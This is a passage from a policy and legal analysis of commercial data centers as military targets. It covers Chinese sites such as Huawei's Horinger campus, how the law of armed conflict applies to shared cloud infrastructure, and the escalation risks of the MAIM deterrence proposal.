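American officials have made broader accusations against Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused it of giving the PLA technical support for operations against American targets. The memo also claimed that Alibaba passed customers' internet addresses and payment records to the Chinese authorities and the PLA. AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) says that the newspaper could not verify the claims and that Alibaba called the report "completely false". The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports* notes that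 the report did not specify which capabilities or operations were involved. Even if true, the claim about customer records would not show that Alibaba hosts military work.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which then had 188 entries. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports two grounds, neither of which concerns cloud services: an alleged affiliation with the body that oversees state-owned companies, and a contribution to China's defense industry through ties to the industry ministry. Alibaba denied any relationship with the oversight body and, on its ties to the ministry, argued that "a regulator is not an affiliate". It also said it held no military certification or license.

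The lawsuit has not settled the matter. In October a judge blocked a related restriction on lobbyists but left Alibaba on the list (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). In a similar case, an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support its listing. The government may have better classified evidence, but being listed does not prove that a company's data centers do military work.

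*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the most specific allegation, a November 2026 New York Times report that Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou with strong military ties. Researchers there have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games, and the lab's director built Alibaba's cloud business. The newspaper also reported that Alibaba used Nvidia chips in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, through a Singapore company called Megaspeed, but could not establish whether any of Megaspeed's chips went to the lab. Alibaba denies doing military work.

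If Chinese military researchers did use chips in Johor, an attacker would have to bomb Malaysia to destroy the chips. Ukraine's command software is similarly protected by being hosted elsewhere in Europe, but there is no sign that China chose foreign data centers for that reason. Export controls are a simpler explanation, since the U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese users get around them by renting computing abroad.

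There is no documented example of PLA work sharing a building with civilian customers. This is weak evidence that such sharing does not happen, because McFaul and Bresnick were studying American chips and had no particular reason to trace data center addresses. A commercial supplier that filled the July 2024 request could easily have used machines next to a bank's.

### Where China is putting its data centers

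China's government wants to move much of the country's computing away from the crowded east coast. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan directs data centers toward regions such as Guizhou in the southwest and Inner Mongolia in the north. Both have cool weather and plenty of renewable energy, according to China Money Network's *China's Data Center Expansion* (2026), and the government aims to nearly double national capacity in five years. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) describes a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge at Huawei's Guizhou site, which make it easy to find.

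Xinhua's *Inside China's ‘unlikely’ AI computing hub* (2026) reports that computing capacity in Inner Mongolia nearly quadrupled in less than two years. In Ulanqab, a city in the region four hours' drive from Beijing, the energy company Envision has finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026).

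Data travels between Ulanqab and Beijing in less than five milliseconds, so a military headquarters in the capital could run AI in Ulanqab's data centers with no noticeable delay. Banks and chatbots benefit from the same speed, and cheap power and cool air are enough to explain the location without a military motive. Moving inland also puts the data centers farther from an enemy's ships, but the published reasons for the plan are about energy and the economy.

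### Huawei's site at Horinger

The best-studied large site is Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity, mostly from satellite pictures. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

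Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) found about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. Their combined computing capacity equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The paper lists three AI buildings in operation, expects a fourth in late December, and projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

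Horinger is large by Chinese standards but far from indispensable. Cottier and Bye think two other sites, one in Ulanqab and one in the eastern city of Wuhu, probably match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million. Horinger's present capacity would be about 4 percent of that, and its share of today's larger total must be smaller.

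No public evidence links Horinger to military work. Cottier and Bye say the campus probably serves "a diverse set of end users" but do not name a military one. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million chips of these two models by March 2026, and Horinger uses only a small share of them, so the PLA's interest in Huawei's chips is not evidence that the campus does military work.

The campus appears to mix different kinds of computing. Its West and South zones have dense cooling, which suits AI chips, while the North zone has too little cooling for them. If the North zone's buildings contain ordinary servers, an attack on the campus's shared power supply could cut off many customers who have nothing to do with AI. Some of those customers might be military, and satellite images could not identify them. The 10 to 20 servers that could have met the PLA's 2024 request would fit in a corner of one hall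 without needing an extra cooling tower.

### Chinese commentary on the 2026 strikes

Two columns on the military channel of the Chinese news portal China.com discuss data centers as targets. Both came from self-published accounts, so they are evidence of an argument circulating in China and not of PLA policy.

In August, 风说道 (2026) argued in *数据中心正在成为导弹的靶子* ("Data centers are becoming targets for missiles") that the United States had made commercial clouds lawful targets by entrusting them with its most important combat capabilities. Citing unnamed media reports, the column claims that Iran's attack on Amazon broke the American AI command chain in the Middle East, cut the efficiency of intelligence analysis by 90 percent and left drones blind. This claim fits badly with the fact that American forces were still bombing Iran in July, months after Amazon's Bahrain region had gone offline. The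 column also dates the first attack in Bahrain to April 30, two months after it happened.

The second column, *俄军为何转向打击乌数据中心* ("Why the Russian military has turned to striking Ukrainian data centers"), published on September 12 by 万顺说事 (2026), is more careful. It points out that military and civilian data in a commercial building are hard to separate physically because they use the same servers, cooling and power. 万顺说事 expects that each time one side widens its target list, the other will have to consider dispersal, backups and moving data abroad. The column also dates a Russian strike on a Kyiv data center called Be-Mobile to September 11, a week before the first reported attack on De Novo, so Russia's campaign probably began earlier than most accounts suggest.

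The reasoning in both columns would apply equally to a Chinese data center that did work for the PLA.

### What an outside planner could know

Public sources give the locations of the three working AI buildings at Horinger, a rough count of their chips and the dates their cooling fans started running, but no list of customers. An American planner relying on these sources who wanted to set back a Chinese AI developer by destroying the buildings, without weakening the PLA, could not know whether the strike would spare the armed forces.

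The planner could still guess that most of the AI the PLA already uses would probably survive the loss of any one commercial site, because the PLA mostly asks for chips on its own premises and can download the models it wants. But this guess is based on notices that the PLA chose to publish. The systems that matter most for retaliation, those that pass orders or control missiles, are the least likely to appear in them. The PLA's habits could also change in a war, when China's government might take over commercial machines for military work.

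Harm to the PLA's future AI is easier to predict. McFaul and Bresnick note that commercial companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and they argue that slowing those companies would also slow the PLA's adoption of AI. They use this argument to support export controls, but it also applies to bombing.

A Chinese planner would have more public information about American sites. The Pentagon publishes rules on which military work may share hardware with civilian customers, and Amazon and Microsoft advertise their Secret and Top Secret regions. The planner could reasonably expect a strike on an ordinary commercial data center to miss most classified work, but could not tell from these rules whether a particular building in Virginia holds a Navy supply database.

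Intelligence agencies may know much more than the public about particular buildings on either side. A spy or an intercepted message could identify a military customer at Horinger fairly easily. Ruling out every military customer would be much harder, because an agency would need to know about all the work done in the building, including any added since its last report.

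## When a shared data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on military objectives. Whether a commercial data center is one depends mainly on what its computers are being used for, so an attacker who doesn't know which customers use it has a legal problem as well as a military one.

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, while Iran, Israel and the United States are not. But Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a guide from July 2026, explains that states universally accept the definition as customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol. These rules govern how states fight, and the UN Charter separately governs whether they may use force, so a target can be lawful even if the state attacking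 it is the aggressor.

### The two-part test

A data center is a lawful target only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

| How it contributes | Meaning | Data center example |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | It is military in character, even when idle | A center that an army built to run its air defenses |
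| Location | It stands in a place that matters militarily | A center inside a secure missile base |
| Purpose | The enemy intends to use it for military action | An unfinished center that an army has arranged to use for targeting |
| Use | It supports military action now | A commercial center running a targeting program tonight |

Civilian infrastructure has no inherent military character, so a commercial data center can usually become a lawful target only through its current or intended military use. Location alone may not settle whether the private data centers planned on American bases are lawful targets, because lawyers disagree about how to treat separate civilian buildings inside a military site.

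Just Security's March analysis of the Amazon strikes calls the threshold for contributing to military action relatively low and says that storing military intelligence or running military AI would meet it. Storing personnel files on park rangers would not meet it. The amount of civilian use does not matter at this stage. A power plant that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes, and the same reasoning applies to a data center where 95 percent of the machines serve civilians.

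The advantage must be military and more than speculative. Economic damage, political embarrassment and pressure to negotiate do not count.

Past use doesn't make a data center a lawful target, which limits attacks on AI training sites. A site that trained a model before the war is not a target just because soldiers now use that model every day. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a site could become targetable if it is currently training a model that armed forces use, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. Whether the Indiana site that helped build Claude would be a lawful target would therefore depend on what it was being used for on the day of the attack.

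A rival could instead argue from the purpose of the Colossus data centers. The American official's sworn statement that Maven would benefit from later versions of Grok is some evidence that they will serve the military in the future. A definite military advantage would be harder to show, because delaying an unfinished model might have no effect on the current war.

### How much military use is enough

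Lawyers disagree about what a data center's contract with an armed force proves. According to Just Security's March analysis, the contract does not matter, because the building itself must serve the military or be certain to do so later. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at West Point, takes a broader view and argues that a contract for military use of a center's equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends. On this view, very powerful computers might also qualify because of what they could do for an army. Just Security's July guide says it is not enough that a building could be converted to military use, and requires evidence reliable enough to convince a reasonable commander that the enemy will use it.

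The difference could affect many buildings, since Amazon has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. If Amazon's share of JWCC made all of them targets, an enemy of the United States would hardly need intelligence about any particular one. The West Point professors do not go that far, since they refer to contracts for specific equipment, but a government that wanted to stretch the law could start from their argument.

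If a targeting program runs in one of six separate buildings on a campus, only that building is a military objective. Views also differ on buildings that the military only partly uses. The majority view treats the whole building as the objective. The July guide favors a minority view, under which only the part in military use qualifies if the attacker can identify it and hit it alone. The minority view would rarely protect the rest of a data center, because fire, smoke and water spread.

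The United States also takes an unusually broad view of economic targets. Its Law of War Manual allows attacks on objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exports that pay for weapons. Supporters cite the American Civil War, when the Union destroyed raw cotton because it was the Confederacy's chief export. *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, by Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, found some support for this view outside the United States. Ecuador's 1989 naval manual uses the same language, and French, Russian and British leaders have defended attacks on the Islamic State's oil because its sales financed the group.

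Most states and specialists reject this view because the link between revenue and fighting is too remote. Nearly every productive business pays taxes, so the American reasoning has no obvious limit. It would let Ukraine attack Yandex's data centers because of the revenue they earn, and it would help Iran justify attacks on Amazon. About 45 percent of the world's 12,000 data centers are in the United States, by Moffet and Travers's count, so American companies have a lot to lose if other countries adopt the American view.

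### Military work that moves between buildings

A data center must meet the test for a lawful target at the time of the attack, and military computing can move between buildings faster than an attacker can plan a strike. Suppose an intelligence agency traces a targeting program to building A on Monday, and the program's operators move it to building B on Wednesday. By Thursday, A may be a civilian object again, and the attacker needs new information before striking either building.

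The attacker could argue that A still qualifies by purpose because the program will return. That argument is stronger if the army has reserved machines in A or the program has a record of switching back every few days, but not if A only has empty servers that could run the program in theory. A is arguably in military use the whole time if it holds a live standby copy. But the attacker can't bomb every building in the region just because the program must be in one of them, since the law requires a separate judgment about each.

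An attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must presume that it is, a rule that the Pentagon's manual also accepts. But the attacker does not need to be certain before striking. According to Just Security's March analysis, how much doubt is acceptable depends partly on the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. An attacker whose strike would cut off hospitals should therefore have better evidence than one about to hit an empty hall.

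### Proportionality and precautions

Attacking a data center may be unlawful even if it qualifies as a military objective. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. Lawyers judge the decision to attack by what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand.

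Deaths, injuries and physical damage count as civilian harm, including indirect harm that the attacker could foresee, such as the death of a patient after a hospital loses its records. Inconvenience doesn't count, so Dubai residents' trouble reaching their bank accounts in March would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's loss of function counts when nobody is physically hurt.

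The United States and Israel treat a shared data center as entirely military once it qualifies as a target, so they would not count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count damage to any servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. Both approaches count harm to staff, neighbors and patients.

The attacker must also take feasible precautions, which include checking the target and looking for a less harmful way to get the same result. Hackers might disable the military accounts, a small weapon might destroy only the hall with the military servers, or a strike at night might kill fewer staff. Article 57 of the protocol also calls for advance warning where circumstances permit. A warning would let a hospital switch to its backup, but it would also let the army move its program, so attackers will seldom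 want to give one.

Moffet and Travers go further and argue that attacking data centers is generally illegal. They consider such a strike likely to be indiscriminate because a missile cannot hit only the military servers in a shared hall. Their argument is strongest if the civilian servers are separate objects. If the building is a single military objective, a missile that destroys it has hit a lawful target, and the protection of civilians depends on the proportionality rule. Capone (2023), writing about attacks on Ukrainian power plants, considers proportionality the most promising protection for shared facilities.

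### What a backup does to the military advantage

Three of the sources disagree about how backups affect the military advantage of destroying a server. The West Point professors argue that destroying a server with satellite images may offer no definite advantage if the same images are stored in several places, which would make the attack unlawful. According to Just Security's March analysis, the strike would still offer a definite advantage, but a small one that could justify very little harm to civilians. UNIDIR holds that the attacker must assess the advantage without considering any backups.

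UNIDIR's rule is the easiest to apply, because attackers seldom know what copies exist. But it is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on the circumstances at the time, which include whether there is a working backup. Just Security's position best fits what happened to Datagroup in Kyiv, where the company kept its services running but lost a site it might have needed after the next attack.

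A hypothetical case shows how much the backup can matter. A commercial data center has 10,000 servers, and an army rents 500 of them for a program that finds 48 targets a day. The other 9,500 hold patient records for twelve hospitals and accounts for several banks. The enemy has reliable evidence of all this. It expects a night strike to kill four technicians, and ten patients to die before the hospitals recover their records.

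| | Army has a working backup | Army has no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Time the program is down | 30 minutes | Three weeks |
| Targets it would have found in that time | 1 | 1,008 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 14 | 14 |
| Likely judgment | Excessive harm, so unlawful | Probably lawful if nothing less harmful would work |

The military's 5 percent share of the servers has very little bearing on whether an attack is lawful. Because the program has no backup, its 500 servers are enough to make the building a military objective, and many commanders would accept 14 deaths to stop the program for three weeks. The enemy would still have to consider whether it could instead hack the program or strike only the hall that houses it. Under the ICRC's approach, it would also have to count damage to the civilian servers as civilian harm.

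If the military has a backup, a strike gains the enemy half an hour and destroys one spare copy. The building might not be a military objective under the West Point professors' reasoning. It would be one under Just Security's reasoning, but 14 deaths would be very hard to justify. The answer could change if the half hour fell during a major assault.

The hospitals' backups, by contrast, could make the strike easier to defend. If the hospitals could switch to another copy of their records within minutes, the expected deaths would fall from 14 to about four. Bank customers' loss of access to their money counts in the calculation only if it causes physical harm.

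### The duty to keep military work apart

The defender also has duties. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives and to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Customary law contains a similar duty, which the Pentagon's manual recognises. The attacker must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions even if the defender ignores these duties.

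Just Security's March analysis suggests three ways to apply the duty to cloud computing. An armed force could avoid shared data centers, as South Korea did when it built a separate center for sensitive defense documents. North Korean attacks on that center in 2017 did not affect civilian services. If a force needs a commercial provider, it could put military work in separate buildings or in portable data centers. If it can do neither, it could at least avoid buildings that serve hospitals and banks.

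American rules meet this standard only in part, since sensitive unclassified work at IL5 can still share a building with a bank.

Moffet and Travers compare a military cloud to a munitions factory, which a state may not place in a residential area, and call for physically separate buildings. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers who advise technology companies, reply that many companies cannot separate military work at present. When an armed force buys an ordinary commercial service, its use may differ from civilian use only in who logs in. Israel has also argued that commercial clouds give it computing power it could not get from state-owned data centers alone. These objections are reasonable for a small customer or a new service but less convincing for a large military, because Amazon and Microsoft have already built separate regions for the Pentagon.

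Separate buildings for military computing show the enemy where to aim, so an army may prefer to stay hidden among civilian customers, but the law forbids using civilians to shield a military objective. The choice between separate and shared buildings is easier to make before a war. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) argues that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face later.

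### Whether data count as an object

The law protects civilian "objects", a word that plainly covers servers but may not cover the files on them. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a training case from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, examines this open question for military, essential civilian and propaganda data. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, concluded that data are not an object because they are intangible.

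On that view, an attacker doesn't have to count the loss of a company's files as damage in itself. The 2.84 percent of data that Yandex Cloud permanently lost would count as damage only if the loss led to physical harm. A hacker who erased a tax register without breaking any equipment might not have attacked a civilian object. Critics object that such records can be worth far more than the machines that store them.

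The opposite view would protect the tax register, but it would also make military files possible targets in their own right. UNIDIR warns that an attacker might then try to justify partly destroying a building to reach the data inside. The attacker would still have to satisfy the two-part test and the rule of proportionality.

### The reasons Iran, Russia and Ukraine gave

Iran said it attacked Amazon sites in March to learn what they did for the enemy. An attacker has to establish this before striking. If the statement accurately describes what Iranian commanders knew, the attack was probably unlawful, even if the sites did host military work.

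Iran's better argument, reported by Hickey and colleagues, was that American forces used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If true, this use would be an effective contribution to military action, but no public evidence supports the claim. Moffet and Travers therefore consider the attacks likely war crimes. Just Security's March analysis is more cautious. It concludes that the strikes were illegal if the centers had no current or nearly certain future military use, but that too little information is public for a definitive judgment.

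The case for Iran's claimed missile attack on Bahrain in July is even weaker. Amazon had already moved its customers out, so the attack would have given Iran almost no military advantage.

Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge the reported strikes on Tehran. If the Bank Sepah building processed pay for Iran's armed forces, it might be a lawful target under the American view, which includes war-sustaining targets. Under the narrower majority view, paying soldiers may be too far removed from the fighting, though a system that soldiers depend on every month is more closely connected to the fighting than ordinary tax revenue is.

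Russia gave reasons that could satisfy the test. A data center that processes intelligence for strikes contributes to military action, and one that supplies a headquarters with internet access may do so too. But Russia made some of its claims about Ukrainian data centers in general, whereas the law requires a judgment about each building. If traffic can easily take another route, destroying one provider's equipment might offer no definite advantage.

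The harm to civilians was also foreseeable. The September attack on Datagroup killed four people, and Ukraine's foreign minister said that the strikes had disrupted air raid warnings. People can die without those warnings, so Russia should have taken the disruption into account. Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime* reports that in 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over earlier strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. To convict someone of a disproportionate attack, the court would need to find that the expected harm was "clearly excessive", which is harder to prove than a breach of the ordinary proportionality rule.

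Russia would have a much better case that the foreign servers running Delta are military objectives, since Ukrainian commanders use Delta to plan attacks. But it would also need a legal basis for using force against the host country, and harm to the servers' other customers would count in the proportionality assessment.

President Zelensky publicly justified the Yandex strikes as retaliation and as a way to reduce Russian bots. Neither is a military advantage, even though O'Brien may consider attacks on Russia's influence campaigns useful. Zelensky had chosen his justification more carefully in July, after drones killed eight employees at two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries. He said then that the warehouses supplied drone parts, which would have made them military objectives if true.

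*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian attacks. According to ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet, the paper argues that Ukraine's strikes may break the law because Ukraine has not confirmed any military use of the sites. The outlet's headline presents the violation as a fact. Ukraine has no general duty to publish its intelligence, so its silence does not prove that it had none.

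Ukraine's legal position also varies from site to site. Striking Sasovo is easier to justify than striking Kaluga or Vladimir because the data center there occupies part of a machine tool factory with links to the defense industry. If the factory was making equipment for the army, it could have been a lawful target regardless of how Yandex's servers were used. The unfinished Sberbank center in Balakovo could qualify only if Ukraine had good evidence of planned military use. The data center in occupied Prymorsk is the simplest case, since Russian forces reportedly used it.

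The argument that a target's revenue funds the war would be weaker for the Yandex strikes than for attacks on oil. Public International Law and Policy Group's *International Humanitarian Law in Focus* (2025) defends Ukrainian strikes on refineries and chemical plants that sustain Russia's war. A refinery may also supply fuel for tanks, so it can qualify as a lawful target without the revenue argument. A data center that runs taxi and food delivery apps would need a comparable military use to qualify on the same basis.

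### Retaliation in kind

YAC News' *Drone strikes hit three Yandex data centres in four days* (2026) describes the Yandex attacks as a response to Russian strikes on the data centers of eight Ukrainian companies. That may explain Ukraine's motive, but it does not make the attacks lawful. Article 52(1), which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so neither may hit a civilian data center in retaliation for a strike on its own. If the target is a military objective, the attacker does not need retaliation as a justification, and a wish for revenge does not by itself make the strike illegal.

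The law is less clear for countries outside the protocol. The United States disputes that customary law bans every reprisal against civilian objects. Even so, a reprisal must meet the strict conditions set out in Just Security's July guide. The victim must first exhaust other remedies, warn the enemy and demand that it stop its illegal conduct. A very senior leader must then approve the reprisal, which must be proportionate. Only the victim may carry it out, and only against the state responsible.

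Iran's July attack fails on the last condition alone. Iran described it as a response to the American bombing of Darkhovin, but the data center was in Bahrain. American ownership of the building did not make Bahrain responsible for the bombing.

### The case for stronger protection

The digital rights group SMEX argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all. It compares them to sewage systems and the electric grid, and points out that an outage could leave hospitals without patient records or cause medication errors. It also wants military and civilian computing to be clearly separated.

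The best evidence for stricter rules comes from attacks on other shared objects. Hathaway and colleagues built a dataset from Pentagon press releases about American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, then compared it with internal Pentagon documents and reporting from the bombed sites. They found that American forces had hit many kinds of shared objects, including water systems, medical facilities, banks and telecommunications sites, much more often than the press releases suggested.

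An attacker can badly misjudge what a building is used for. In March 2017 the American-led coalition bombed a former boarding school near Raqqa that housed displaced families. The coalition called it an Islamic State headquarters and said that no civilians had been harmed, but later accepted Human Rights Watch's figure of at least 40 civilian deaths. A data center is even harder to assess from outside, because an analyst watching it from above can't see its users.

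Hathaway and Revkin propose three changes to the law. Attackers would have to count civilians' loss of a shared object as harm, even under the American and Israeli approach. War-sustaining objects would not be lawful targets. Attackers would also have to consider indirect harm and the cumulative effect of repeated strikes.

The last proposal suits data centers particularly well, because a first strike that causes no outage can still use up the spare capacity that hospitals and banks would need after a second strike. A commander who expects more strikes should take this loss into account.

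Lawyers who defend the existing test agree with some of this. Just Security's July guide also rejects the war-sustaining argument and says attackers must consider foreseeable indirect harm. But it denies that continued civilian use makes a building immune. Otherwise, an army could shield its targeting system from attack by running it next to a hospital's records. SMEX partly concedes this point when it urges governments and companies to take precautions so that data centers "do not become lawful targets".

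The evidence from Iraq and Syria can also be read as supporting better enforcement rather than new rules. The Raqqa strike went wrong largely because the coalition misjudged who was in the building. Existing rules already require an attacker to check, so enforcing them better might have prevented the mistake. Hathaway and Revkin would reply that vague rules are harder to enforce, and that powerful states have used the vagueness to widen their lists of targets.

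The ICRC is working on a more limited measure, a digital emblem that would mark the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organizations as protected. Hickey and colleagues report that a prototype was announced in July 2026. The emblem could help a hacker or a military planner recognise a hospital's servers, but it would not settle whether it is lawful to bomb a building that houses both those servers and a targeting program.

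## Deterrence by threatening AI data centers when armed forces use them too

Even a lawful strike can start a larger war. The victim's government has to guess within minutes or hours what the attacker wants, long before anyone settles whether the building was a military objective. That guess matters a great deal for MAIM because the AI projects MAIM would threaten may share buildings, power or software with the victim's armed forces.

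### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed MAIM in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might locate every hidden submarine or build a defense that stops every missile, leaving its rivals unable to retaliate. A state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would disable a superintelligence project rather than wait for either outcome, and that a government expecting this has less reason to start one.

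The paper describes a series of increasingly serious actions, listed in the table below. The last column is an inference about how each could affect military customers of the same cloud provider.

| Step | Examples | Possible effect on military work |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | None, unless the victim mistakes it for sabotage |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Small, unless military programs use the same chips |
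| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data center or its power plant, deleting code | Work in the building may stop |
| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | Work in the building may stop for months |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Backups may fail along with the original programs |

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the lower steps and call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". They want governments to agree on what each step means, so that a victim doesn't mistake a cyberattack for something worse. They also advise building large AI data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Inspections could help rivals tell a destabilizing project from a data center that only runs consumer services.

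MAIM works best if the victim can also tell an attack on its AI project from an attack on its armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to exist alongside nuclear deterrence, so a state that lost a data center would still have its nuclear weapons. It could safely hold back only if it believed those weapons were not the next target.

The paper's advice on inspections does not cover a site where an AI training run shares a campus with a military program. It also urges states to integrate AI into military command, which could make such sites more common. Commercial sites already mix different kinds of work. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that two of the Yandex sites Ukraine struck handled both everyday cloud services and AI.

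### Entanglement in nuclear command

Strategists studied a similar problem during the Cold War. Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* examined how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side planning it. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts the book among the most important works on entanglement.

In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, gives the example of China's DF-26 missile, which can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces might destroy nuclear DF-26s that they believed were conventional, and China could see this as an attack on its ability to retaliate.

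The same thing can happen with the systems that watch for attacks and pass on orders. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that conventional weapons increasingly threaten satellites and other systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If China disabled an American warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get past American defenses, the United States would also lose part of its ability to detect nuclear launches.

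*Escalation through Entanglement* describes several ways the attack on the satellite could lead to nuclear use. The United States might feel pressure to use its nuclear forces before it lost them, which strategists call crisis instability. It might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or it might worry that it would soon be too blind to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and act while it still could. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window".

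### How a limited strike could look like a disarming one

A strike on a data center could create similar pressures. Suppose an attacker destroys two data centers to stop a training run. The victim's officers see the explosions and find that a targeting map and a supply program have stopped working. The attacker announces that it wanted only to stop the AI project and has no further targets. The victim can't rely on that, because an attacker planning a disarming strike would have reason to say the same.

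The victim doesn't yet know what else was in the buildings, whether the backups will start or whether more missiles are coming. As a precaution, it sends submarines to sea, moves its mobile missiles and puts bombers on alert. The attacker sees all this by satellite. It may take the moves for preparation to launch and may put its own nuclear forces on alert. Both governments now have more reason to fear waiting than they did an hour earlier.

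Hacking could cause the same confusion without a physical strike. An intruder who reaches a cloud's control plane to spy on a training run might also gain access to military accounts, and the victim can't tell at first whether the intruder came to read files or delete them. Cortino and Murphy (2026) warn in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack on parts of nuclear command could mistake it for an attack on its capabilities and blame the wrong country.

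Still, losing a data center should be less likely to lead to escalation than losing a warning satellite. The United States has six of its current infrared warning satellites, according to Cortino and Murphy, and can't replace one quickly, whereas engineers can copy a program to another data center if they still have the files and a place to run them. More importantly, a state that loses a data center can probably still use its satellites and radars to see whether missiles are coming. That gives it more reason to wait than it would have after losing a warning satellite.

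Data centers are worse than warning satellites in one respect, because a careful attacker could destroy an important military program in a commercial building without knowing it was there. Governments know roughly what a warning satellite does, so the same attacker can avoid it.

A data center's location could also lead the victim to mistake what is being attacked, whatever the building contains. Defense.info counts more than 300 data centers in three counties of Northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon and the CIA. For most of its flight, a long-range missile aimed at one of them could look like a missile aimed at the Pentagon. Building AI data centers in remote areas would reduce this risk only if those areas were also far from nuclear forces. The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in silos across the Midwest, and a missile aimed at a nearby data center could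 look like an attack on the silos.

### A simple estimate of the loss

The effect of a strike on a particular military function depends on three shares, which multiply together:

*loss = share of the function that needs the cloud × share of that cloud at the struck sites × share not restored in time*

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe an attack on sites that hold 30 percent of the cloud capacity each function uses.

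| Function | Time allowed for recovery | Needs the cloud | At the struck sites | Not restored in time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | 30 minutes | 1% | 30% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Conventional targeting | 6 hours | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| Supply | 1 week | 80% | 30% | 10% | 2.4% |

In this example, supply relies on the cloud more than targeting does but loses much less, because its staff have a week to restore the programs. Nuclear launch has almost no time to recover, but it barely uses the cloud.

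The estimate assumes that undamaged sites can take over some of the work, but a planned attack can hit those sites too, as happened to Yandex. If the attacker instead hit sites with 90 percent of the cloud capacity at once, fewer copies would survive and users would compete for the remaining machines, so the share of work not restored in time would also rise.

| Function | Not restored in time | Loss when 90% is hit | Increase over the smaller attack |
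|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | 100% | 0.9% | 3 times |
| Conventional targeting | 100% | 54% | 6 times |
| Supply | 60% | 43% | 18 times |

The attack hits three times as much of the cloud, but the loss to supply is 18 times as large. A planner who multiplied the effect of losing one site by the number of sites would badly underestimate the loss from a simultaneous attack.

These averages can hide a single point of failure, like the coastal radio station in the earlier submarine example. A program that every launch order had to pass through would be one, even if it used very little computing. Without a single point of failure, an attacker has to get close to 100 percent to disarm a nuclear state.

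### What American nuclear forces depend on

The 1 percent figure for nuclear launch is therefore the most important number in the table, and the best public evidence on it is American.

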